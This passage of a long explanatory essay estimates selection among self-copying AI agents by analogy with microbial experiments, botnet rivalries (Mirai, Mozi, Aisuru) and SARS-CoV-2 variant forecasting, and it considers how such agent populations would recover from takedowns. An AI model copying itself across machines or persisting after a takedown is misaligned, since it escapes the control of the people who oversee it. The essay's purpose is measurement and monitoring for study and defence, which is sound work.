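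The difference appeared when the team shocked the cultures by diluting them 32,000-fold for one day. All six populations of pure cooperators recovered, while all six mixed populations died out. Below the critical size, selection favored the cooperators again, but their share rose too slowly to save the population. Mixed populations could withstand shocks only about a fifth as large as pure ones.

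Mixed populations were also more likely to survive when the change was gradual. When the team suddenly and permanently raised the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, only one of six mixed populations survived. When they made the same increase in two steps, ten days apart, all six survived. If AI agents behaved similarly, a population full of cheaters could look as large and stable as a cooperative one but collapse after a sudden takedown, while gradual removal would give cooperators time to recover.

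A collapse can also help cooperators if the population is divided into groups. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues showed this in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (2017), using engineered bacteria that needed a shared compound to survive a lethal stress. When cheaters have reduced a population to a few survivors, each new group starts with fewer founders, so more groups contain only cooperators. A takedown that left a few agents on separate accounts could have the same effect, and the population that grew back might cooperate more than the original.

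## What does competition among malware show?

For more than twenty years, malicious programs have copied themselves between computers and deleted each other. Of the software populations researchers have counted, they are the closest to a free-living, competing one. Some variants spread and then declined within weeks. But people write the variants and often start the copying too, so a variant may spread because of its operator's choices rather than its code.

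### Two early rivalries

In early 2004, three email worms competed for Windows computers. Bagle and Mydoom appeared in January, and Netsky followed in February. Many versions of Netsky deleted the other two worms from the computers they reached. The worms' authors insulted each other in their code and kept releasing new versions. Netsky's author, a student named Sven Jaschan, had released more than two dozen by the time German police arrested him in May. Jaschan made every improvement to Netsky himself, and each copy inherited whatever its version contained.

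SpyEye and Zeus were kits for stealing bank logins. In early 2010, SpyEye's author added an option that removed Zeus from a computer. That October, Zeus's author reportedly handed his source code to SpyEye's author, so the losing program's code survived through a business deal. Both kits spread mainly through the criminals who bought and distributed them rather than by copying themselves, so the concept of fitness hardly applies.

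No reliable public count appears to exist of the computers that changed hands in either rivalry, so neither can provide a selection coefficient.

### How researchers counted Mirai

The Mirai malware appeared on August 1, 2016. It infected home routers, cameras and video recorders that still had their default passwords and joined them into a botnet, a network of infected devices that an operator commands through control servers. Mirai's operators used the botnet to take websites offline by flooding them with traffic.

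Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), measured Mirai's spread by monitoring 4.7 million unused internet addresses. Infected devices probed random addresses to find new victims, and Mirai's probes had a distinctive pattern. Over seven months, these probes came from 55.4 million addresses, far more than the number of infected devices, because internet providers keep reassigning addresses. The team therefore counted the devices that were probing at the start of each hour. They found 200,000 to 300,000 in September 2016, a peak of 600,000 in late November and about 100,000 by the end of February.

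Mirai's early growth rate was a poor predictor of its later growth. At first, it doubled in size about every 75 minutes. It grew from 11,000 devices after ten minutes to 64,500 after 20 hours, which averaged nearly eight hours per doubling.

On September 30, 2016, Mirai's source code became public, and other people started their own botnets with it. Antonakakis and colleagues told these apart by their control servers, which fell into 33 groups with no shared infrastructure. To compare sizes, they counted how often devices at one large US internet provider looked up each group's servers. The original botnet led until early October, when two newer ones overtook it. At their peaks, the three largest groups had 61,440, 58,335 and 36,378 lookups a day, and the fourth had fewer than 10,000. These counts are only a rough measure of share, since a single US provider may not represent a population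 concentrated in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam.

The variants differed mainly in their password lists and in the kinds of device they could infect. Frequent changes did not guarantee success. One group added new passwords rapidly but ranked only 19th of 33, while the group with the most lookups showed no changes in the samples the team collected. A new way into certain home routers had the clearest effect and drove the November peak. The gain was brief, probably because the provider Deutsche Telekom soon repaired its customers' routers. Much of that growth came from devices that earlier versions could not infect, so it did not require displacing other variants.

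### Thirty-nine variants on the same devices

In early 2018, Harm Griffioen and Christian Doerr tracked how individual devices passed from one variant to another. Their 2020 paper, *Examining Mirai's Battle over the Internet of Things*, is also a chapter of Griffioen's (2022) dissertation, *Cyber Threat Intelligence*. For six weeks they ran 7,500 decoy devices, which received 300 million login attempts from 203,920 addresses. Most variants sent their own name when they tried to log in, and the researchers identified 39. The most widespread were MIORI (75,249 addresses), the version still named MIRAI (62,235) and JOSHO (23,487).

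A flaw in Mirai's random number generator let researchers work out when each infection had begun. They treated an infection as over when its probes stopped. The decoys had good coverage. When a large network operator checked its own traffic records for one day, it found only 2.9% more attacking addresses than the decoys had recorded.

Names define variants imperfectly, though. About 7% of the devices that reported the name MIRAI had an altered list of addresses to avoid, so a single name could cover several heritable versions.

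Mirai infections were short, with routers staying infected for 12 hours on average. The malware runs only in a device's memory, so a restart removes it but leaves the device as vulnerable as before. The average wait until the next infection was 33 hours, but only 1.5 hours when the same variant returned. Griffioen and Doerr suspect, but could not prove, that operators kept lists of devices they had already controlled and quickly reinfected those devices.

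Devices that had been infected before accounted for 88.5% of all new infections. About 28,000 devices switched from one variant to another at least once, while 175,000 only ever carried one variant. Mirai normally closed the entrance it had used, which kept rivals out until the next restart. (An oversight in its code left some devices open, and 8.9% carried more than one variant at a time.) Variants therefore competed mostly to be the first to infect a vacant device. This resembles the death-birth updating described earlier, in which an agent disappears and others then compete for its place.

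An infection could block rival malware even when it was no use to anyone. In an interview published by the cybercrime news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a researcher recalled that many devices were "orphaned" when the first Mirai botnet's control server went down. They kept trying to contact the offline server.

Larger botnets refilled vacancies faster, probably because they had more devices searching. The correlation between a variant's size and the time it took to acquire a device was −0.5. Griffioen and Doerr say this explains half the difference between variants, but a correlation of −0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance. By either figure, part of a common variant's advantage came from the number of devices it already held rather than from its code.

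A botnet's success also depended on where it spread. MASUTA's operator added one default login for an old video recorder, and the botnet grew from 810 devices to 3,455 in a single day, with all the new infections in Vietnam. On another network, MASUTA infections lasted 32 minutes on average and MIORI infections 106 minutes. Infections by a third botnet, Hajime, lasted nine times that network's average. Griffioen and Doerr think the malware often crashed the devices, so a variant that suited one provider's routers could fail on another's.

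### Spread without mutation

These records clearly show that some malware variants gained devices while others lost them. They are much weaker evidence of natural selection acting on undirected mutations, because operators designed the changes and decided which versions to release.

In most Mirai variants, new devices also got the malware from a central server rather than from the device that found them. An infected device reported each new victim to the server, which installed whatever version the operator was distributing, even if the reporting device ran an older one. This is close to the one-rooted network described earlier, so a random error on one device would have no lasting effect, even if it was useful.

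People chose useful changes from one botnet and copied them into others. Griffioen and Doerr saw new passwords appear in one variant and then in others. Operators of smaller botnets copied heavily from larger ones. A few of MIORI's passwords came from MIRAI, which had none copied from other botnets. Through this horizontal transfer, a successful password could spread even as the variant that introduced it declined.

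The central servers also helped keep the population going. Over the study, an average of 27,182 devices became infected each day and 26,757 were cleaned. Griffioen and Doerr estimated that each infection led to 1.0033 new ones. That would barely sustain the population, and the figure probably includes devices that operators infected directly from their own servers. They conclude that Mirai and its variants would have died out without these repeated infections from the servers. If so, the fitness of an infected device was below one, counting only the copies it caused itself.

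Mozi, a botnet that appeared in 2019, is a better test of what malware does without people. Each infected device stores the program and passes its own copy to the next device, so copies inherit from their parents. In late 2023, someone disabled the malware with an update, and no operator has visibly maintained it since. Yet Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen counted about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025 in *MoZombie*. Earlier studies found 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. The population has kept replacing itself without anyone starting new copies.

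The malware has not visibly evolved. Mohammed and colleagues unpacked 347 samples and sorted them into five versions by the text they contained. All five kept spreading, and no new version appeared during the study. There were many chances for mutation, since the team's scans recorded roughly 350,000 nodes in about four months, counting a device that was cleaned and reinfected as a new node. The study could still have missed a rare mutant. If one device in 500 had carried a new version, a random set of 347 samples would have had an even chance of missing it, and sorting by text would not have detected a change that left the text alone. Still, the result is what we would expect if the malware copies its file exactly.

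One of the five versions did become more common from August 2025. Around the start of September, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014, and devices there were spreading that version. The team suspects that someone connected a batch of old, vulnerable devices. The version may simply have been the first to reach them, in which case its rise is little evidence of its fitness.

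### What happens after a takedown?

A takedown often disables a botnet's control servers but leaves the devices vulnerable, so rivals can take them over. In August 2025, US authorities arrested the alleged operator of Rapper Bot, which controlled about 65,000 devices according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). After what was apparently the same takedown, a rival botnet called Aisuru captured more than a quarter of the freed devices almost immediately, according to CryptoRank's summary of a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Crypto News Navigator's account puts the number of freed devices at 95,000. Aisuru therefore gained at least 16,000 or 24,000 devices, depending on which total is right.

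This is the clearest published figure for how a takedown benefited a survivor, but it doesn't show that Aisuru was fitter than its remaining rivals. If Aisuru already had a quarter share among the survivors, it would have captured a quarter of the vacancies without any advantage. Estimating s requires Aisuru's share among the survivors before the takedown, which no public source appears to give.

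Aisuru was also growing by other means. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* cites data from the security team Black Lotus Labs in which the number of daily active bots rose from about 50,000 to 200,000 within weeks. The devices freed from Rapper Bot would account for only a small part of that increase.

Aisuru's code descends from the Mirai code released in 2016, according to KrebsOnSecurity, so parts of that program have persisted for nine years under different operators. In remarks quoted in a lecture by SIDN Labs, the research arm of the Dutch internet registry, Google security engineer Damian Menscher suggests that publishing Aisuru's code might help, because more operators would then divide the limited supply of devices and none would control too many. That is roughly what happened to Mirai, although the total number of infected devices also rose for a time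 after its code became public.

By January 2026, a newer botnet called Kimwolf had spread to more than two million devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity. On March 19, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany seized the control servers of the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets, which together had infected over three million devices.

The security company Bitsight recorded Aisuru's operators sending an average of 1,559 attack commands a day before the takedown, none for about three weeks afterwards, and 521 a day once the botnet returned (*Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?*). This two-thirds drop in commands doesn't show how many devices the operators kept, because they could have sent the same number after losing half the devices or hardly any.

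Aisuru and Kimwolf are also not a clear case of two competing variants, because Bitsight found that they shared infrastructure and thinks the same people may run both. It suspects that the operators had moved one line of business, renting out infected devices as relays, from Aisuru to Kimwolf, so a shift of devices between the two could simply be the operators' choice. Other botnets were ready to compete for any devices the takedown released. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* reports that researchers at Nokia Deepfield described a new Mirai variant at almost the same time. No public count appears to show how the three million devices were divided afterwards.

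### Does any case give a selection coefficient?

The three values of s in this table are derived from observations above, with some assumptions. The studies themselves do not report these values.

| Observation | Selection coefficient at face value |
|---|---|
| MASUTA's growth from 810 to 3,455 devices in a day | 0.7 for MASUTA |
| MIORI infections lasting 3.3 times as long as MASUTA's on one network | 2.3 for MIORI over MASUTA |
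| Mozi's versions staying fairly stable for seven months | Below about 0.01 between versions |

For the first value, MASUTA's growth rate was ln(3,455/810), or 1.45 per day, while the whole population was roughly steady. Multiplying this by half a day, the average length of a router infection, gives about 0.7. The length of an infection stands in for the length of a copying generation, which nobody measured. More importantly, the advantage didn't last, because MASUTA quickly used up the supply of devices it had found in one country. At 1.45 per day, it would have passed 200,000 devices within three days, but the decoys recorded it at only 5,338 addresses in six weeks.

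The second value follows from the formula fitness = attempts × success rate × lifetime if MIORI and MASUTA differed only in lifetime, but they almost certainly differed in other ways too. The two values favor opposite variants because they come from networks with different devices. An average over all networks would depend on where the vulnerable devices were.

Reinfection makes a count of copies ambiguous. Suppose that each infection of a router lasts 12 hours, until a restart clears it, and that the same operator reinfects the router 1.5 hours later. In 30 days the router would have about 53 infections. Counting each one as a descendant would make the variant look very successful, even though it has never spread beyond its first device. Counting occupied devices avoids this error but hides how often the device had to be reinfected.

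Operators can distort the estimate in either direction. Mirai's operators kept adding devices from central servers, which makes the code look better at spreading than it was. According to the US complaint described by KrebsOnSecurity, Rapper Bot's operators deliberately kept their botnet at a "Goldilocks" size, large enough for powerful attacks but still manageable. Its growth would understate how fast the program could have spread.

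Mozi avoids the problem because it appears to have no operator. Its infections last two days on average. If that is also the time between copies, seven months is about 100 generations, and a doubling of the ratio between two versions in that time would mean an s of about 0.7%. Mohammed and colleagues describe the number of devices spreading each version as relatively stable, apart from the one that rose in August, so most differences in fitness were probably no larger than 0.7%. This is the most defensible of the three values, but it is a rough upper limit rather than a measurement. The versions also differ in little more than login details and a few other strings, so the result is not evidence of how strongly selection would act on agents with more important differences.

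## How can a growth advantage be measured?

An observer can estimate a variant's advantage by counting variant and resident agents on at least two dates. Suppose that random samples contain 2% variant agents at first and 20% thirty days later. The logarithm of the odds rises from ln(2/98) = −3.892 to ln(20/80) = −1.386. Under constant selection the log odds follow a straight line, and its slope is the difference between the two daily growth rates:

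(−1.386 + 3.892)/30 ≈ 0.084 per day.

If the copying generation lasts τ days, the selection coefficient follows from

ln(1 + s) = slope × τ.

For a five-day generation, ln(1 + s) is about 0.42, so s is about 0.52.

With samples from more dates, statisticians usually fit the line by logistic regression. This method uses the counts of agents directly, so it gives larger samples more weight and can include a sample with no variant agents, whose log odds would be minus infinity. For several variants, multinomial logistic regression fits a separate line for each one relative to a common reference.

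### Sampling error and generation time

If a sample contains k variant agents and n − k residents, its log odds have a variance of roughly 1/k + 1/(n − k). The variance of the rise is the sum of the variances for the two dates. The next table applies this to the example.

| Agents sampled on each date | Variant agents found | 95% interval for s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2, then 20 | 0.19 to 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 20, then 200 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
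| 10,000 | 200, then 2,000 | 0.48 to 0.56 |

About 90% of the uncertainty comes from the first date, when the variant is rare, so extra early samples help most. (With only two variant agents, the formula itself is rough.)

Larger samples don't correct the error in s caused by a wrong generation time. In the example, s would be 0.40 if a generation lasted four days and 0.79 if it lasted seven. A forecast in calendar time avoids this problem because it needs only the slope. Another 30 days at the same slope would take the variant to 75%, however long a generation lasts.

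If the variant also copies sooner than the resident, the conversion needs both generation times and both growth rates. Suppose the generation time is five days for residents and four for variants. If the number of residents is steady, a slope of 0.084 means a variant agent leaves 40% more copies than a resident. If the residents are growing at 0.1 per day, the same slope means only 26% more. *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control* warns that ignoring differences in generation time can bias estimates for virus variants.

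### How researchers measured Alpha's advantage

The best-tested case is SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Its Alpha variant, which spread through England in late 2020, was unusually easy to count because a deletion in its spike gene made one common test miss that gene. Laboratories could therefore recognize most Alpha cases without sequencing them.

Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7*, fitted several regressions to UK data. In one, the estimated growth rate of B.1.1.7, the Alpha variant, was 0.104 per day higher than that of the previously dominant variant. If a generation lasts 5.5 days, this means each Alpha case caused 77% more infections than a case of the earlier variant (95% interval 73% to 81%).

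That interval is misleadingly narrow. Other models the team fitted to UK data gave estimates from 43% to 83%, and some of their intervals didn't overlap, so the choice of model mattered more than sampling error.

The estimate also depends on the generation time, since the same slope would imply a 63% advantage at 4.7 days and 97% at 6.5 days. *Changes in symptomatology, reinfection, and transmissibility associated with the SARS-CoV-2 variant B.1.1.7* found an advantage of 35% and cited another estimate of 33%, which assumed a generation time of 4.7 days. A shorter generation time therefore explains only part of the gap between the high and low estimates.

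You also can't tell from a slope whether a variant infects more people or infects them sooner. Lockdowns helped to separate these explanations for the Alpha variant. When each case causes fewer than one new case on average, a variant whose only advantage is a shorter generation time declines faster than the others, so its share should fall. Davies and colleagues found that a model with only this advantage wrongly predicted a fall in Alpha's share in late December 2020. Weekly case counts from 42 areas of England were also evidence against this model. Alpha cases rose while other cases fell in 97 of 168 comparisons, and the reverse happened only once. A takedown aimed at all variants could provide a similar test for AI agents.

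### How accurate are the forecasts?

Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024), in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, reconstructed the data available for eight countries on each of 24 dates in 2022 and used them to forecast each variant's share 30 days ahead. With multinomial logistic regression, the median error was between 0.5 and 1.9 percentage points, depending on the country, but the mean error was between 5.8 and 12.0 points, because most forecasts were nearly right but a few were badly wrong. The method was still much more accurate than assuming that the latest shares wouldn't change. In the United States, its mean error was 6.3 points, compared with 13.1 under that assumption.

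New variants were the hardest to forecast. Their estimated advantages often changed sharply during the first one to three weeks, when few sequences were available. Abousamra and colleagues found that 200 sequences a week gave most of the achievable accuracy and that more than 1,000 added little. The variants they studied spread rapidly, so measuring a 5% advantage would take more data or more time.

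A later evaluation, *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026), scored model estimates that teams submitted in real time each week from October 2024 to June 2025. The baseline was a multinomial logistic regression that pooled recent sequences from the whole country and gave every state the same estimate. Outside California, no other model clearly beat it. In California, two models with faster and more complete local data did 1% to 2% better than the baseline.

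Sequencing had become so sparse that pooling data across states helped more than modeling each state separately. That advantage may not last, because MacArthur and colleagues note that the baseline has done worse in more recent rounds. During the one variant takeover they examined closely, the models again tended to do worst at the start.

### Founder effects and repeated introductions

A variant can also rise because its first carriers happened to be where growth was rapid (a founder effect) or because new carriers keep arriving from outside. Both probably helped the SARS-CoV-2 variant 20E (EU1), described in *Emergence and spread of a SARS-CoV-2 variant through Europe* (Hodcroft, Zuber and colleagues, 2021). It spread early among farm workers in northeastern Spain, and summer travelers then carried it across Europe hundreds of times. By early autumn 2020 it made up 15% to 80% of sequences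 in many countries.

Hodcroft and colleagues found no evidence that the variant was more transmissible. In their model, imported cases spread no faster than others, yet the variant's share rose in the same pattern as in the real data. The model underestimated the final share, by as much as 11-fold in some countries. The team attributes this mostly to undercounted infections among travelers. Consistent with this, German records showed about twice as many cases from Spain as the model predicted. The rise also slowed or stopped in most countries after the holiday season, as expected if travel had caused it.

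The same thing could happen with agents if an operator keeps starting new ones of the variant type. If these replaced about 0.7% of the population each day, a variant with no advantage would also rise from 2% to 20% in 30 days. Selection could produce the same shares on the first and last day, so telling the two apart requires a sample from in between. On day 15, the variant's share would be 6.7% under selection and 11.5% under steady introductions.

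### Uneven sampling

Some variants are easier to detect than others. *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance* (Wohl, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a variant produces more virus in each patient, so tests find it more often and more of its samples are good enough to sequence. The variant makes up 2% of infections but 2.7% of the usable samples.

This bias multiplies the odds by a constant, about 1.37 here. It moves the line up without changing its slope, so the estimate of s stays correct. The slope changes only if the bias changes over time. Suppose a security company gradually improves its scanner over 30 days, until it is twice as good at finding one variant. This adds ln(2)/30, or 0.023 per day, to the slope. With a five-day generation, a variant with no advantage would seem to have an s of 0.12.

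Reporting delays can cause a similar error. In February 2025, the newest US data available to MacArthur and colleagues showed one variant jumping from under 25% to 50% of sequences in a week. Once the late sequences arrived, the rise turned out to be gradual. The two California models therefore excluded the latest 30 days of data.

Pooling data from different places is also risky. If sampling shifts towards places where a variant is already common, its overall share appears to rise even if its share in each place stays the same. Analysts can avoid this by giving each place its own starting share while estimating a common slope.

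### Changing environments

Even a correctly measured slope may change over time. In *SARS-CoV-2 evolution on a dynamic immune landscape*, a variant's relative fitness depends on how many people it can still infect compared with its competitors, and that fitness changes as immunity builds up and wanes. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* reports that selection also changed after British Columbia introduced restrictions in March 2021.

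Restrictions can change the slope without changing the ratio of the two fitnesses. Suppose residents make 0.2 working copies a day, variants make 0.3, and both have a removal rate of 0.1 a day. The slope is 0.1 per day. If a new defense blocks half of all copies, the slope falls to 0.05, although variants still make 50% more copies than residents. An observer who assumed a fixed generation time would wrongly conclude that s had fallen.

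### Hitchhiking

A useless change can spread because the lineage that carries it also has a useful one. Biologists call this hitchhiking. An odd file name, for instance, could become common among agents because it first appeared in a lineage with a better copying script.

Obermeyer, Jankowiak and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of 6.4 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes identifies mutations associated with fitness*, tried to separate useful mutations from hitchhikers. They sorted the genomes into 3,000 groups and estimated the effects of 2,904 mutations by modeling each group's growth rate as the sum of the effects of its mutations. If a mutation arises independently in many lineages and those lineages tend to outgrow their relatives, hitchhiking is a less likely explanation.

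The top-ranked mutation arose in 33 lineages and had an estimated advantage of 5.1% per generation. Another of the top five arose in only two, so its effect is harder to separate from those of the mutations around it. Obermeyer and colleagues caution that such data can't prove that a mutation causes faster growth. Their model also leaves out mutations that work only in combination.

Sharing information between lineages did help with early warning. The model identified the high fitness of the Omicron variant BA.2 from 76 sequences, partly because it had already estimated the effects of many of the same mutations in other lineages. Its forecasts for major variants were reliable for one to two months. With agents, researchers could test a change directly by adding it to one of two identical versions and letting them compete.

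### Replicate populations and models with drift

A variant with no advantage should become more common in some populations and less common in others. If it starts at 50% in ten separate populations, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming more common in all ten.

The SARS-CoV-2 variant R.1 shows why it matters to measure a growth advantage in more than one population. In *Estimating the strength of selection for new SARS-CoV-2 variants*, van Dorp, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) estimated R.1's s at 0.33 from Japanese data alone. But R.1 showed no advantage in other countries, and its share in Japan began to fall in mid-March 2021, when the model predicted further growth. Davies and colleagues found an advantage for Alpha everywhere they looked, estimating it at 55% in Denmark, 74% in Switzerland and 59% in the United States. *Introduction and transmission of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7,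 Alpha variant, in Denmark* found an advantage of 58% during a period when restrictions did not change.

Replicates are weaker evidence of a growth advantage if they share a cause. The 20E (EU1) variant rose in many countries because travelers brought it to all of them. Van Dorp and colleagues therefore also fitted a model that gives each country its own selection coefficient and immigration rate. In this model, immigration accounted for much of the Beta variant's rise in the Netherlands, and the estimated selection coefficient was lower than in a model without immigration.

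Other models estimate drift from the counts. The method that Yu and colleagues used on English data allows for counts that vary more than random sampling alone would explain, for instance because several samples come from one outbreak. If the variance is five times as large as expected, 1,000 samples provide as much information as 200 independent ones. In the team's simulations, ignoring this extra noise made drift look stronger than it was. Once analysts estimate drift from variants with no apparent advantage, they can calculate how far another variant could have risen by luck.

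If analysts test 1,000 variants that have no advantage, about 25 will seem by chance to have a statistically significant one at the usual 95% level. Analysts who notice a variant because it has risen therefore need later data or another population to test whether its advantage is real.

### How many observations would reveal a 5% edge?

A 5% edge raises the variant's log odds by ln(1.05), or 0.049, per generation. For the 95% interval to have an 80% chance of excluding zero, the total rise must be about 2.8 times its standard error. The next table gives the total number of agents to sample, half on each of two dates, when sampling is random and the population is so large that drift is negligible.

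| Generations between samples | Variant near 50% | Variant starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53,000 | 1.3 million |
| 10 | 540 | 11,000 |
| 30 | 70 | 920 |

Observing a variant for longer is a much more efficient way to measure its growth advantage than counting more agents. When the variant makes up about 50% of the population, observing it for ten times as long cuts the required sample about a hundredfold.

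In a small population, however, drift can hide a 5% edge even if someone counts every agent. Near a share of 50%, drift adds a variance of about 4/Ne to the log odds in each generation, where Ne is the effective population size. An experiment therefore has an 80% chance of detecting the edge only if

Ne × generations × replicate populations ≈ 13,000.

A single population with an Ne of 1,000 would need about 13 generations, as would ten populations with an Ne of 100 each.

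### What records would AI agents require?

To make such an estimate for agents, observers would first need a stable way to tell variants apart. A digital fingerprint should cover only what copies inherit, such as weights, instructions and code. A fingerprint of all an agent's files would be too sensitive, because every copy may have different logs and file paths. If observers later redefine a variant, they also have to reclassify the old samples. MacArthur and colleagues did this for viruses, using the same version of the classification to sort the sequences for each estimate and those for its later evaluation.

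The chance of detecting a variant should not depend on what it does, or at least any bias from this should stay constant. An agent that scans many machines is easier to notice than a quiet one, a problem that also limited the botnet counts. Random inspections of cloud servers would be better than reports from victims, but a cloud provider could inspect only its own servers.

Each record needs the date the agent was running, not just the date someone reported it. Records of descent would show whether 100 variant agents came from one successful lineage or from 100 separate launches by an operator, and would also reveal any horizontal transfer. The start times of parents and copies would give the length of a copying generation, which observers would have to measure separately for each variant.

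A laboratory could record all of this, but existing experiments are too small to detect a 5% edge. The worm that Guan and colleagues built ran on 15 separate networks, with about 20 copies and five generations in each. If Ne equaled the number of copies, the total would be 20 × 5 × 15 = 1,500, far below the required 13,000. Even if half the agents had started as a fitter variant, the experiment could reliably have detected only an edge of about 16% or more. Detecting a 5% edge would take roughly 130 runs, each on one network of this size.
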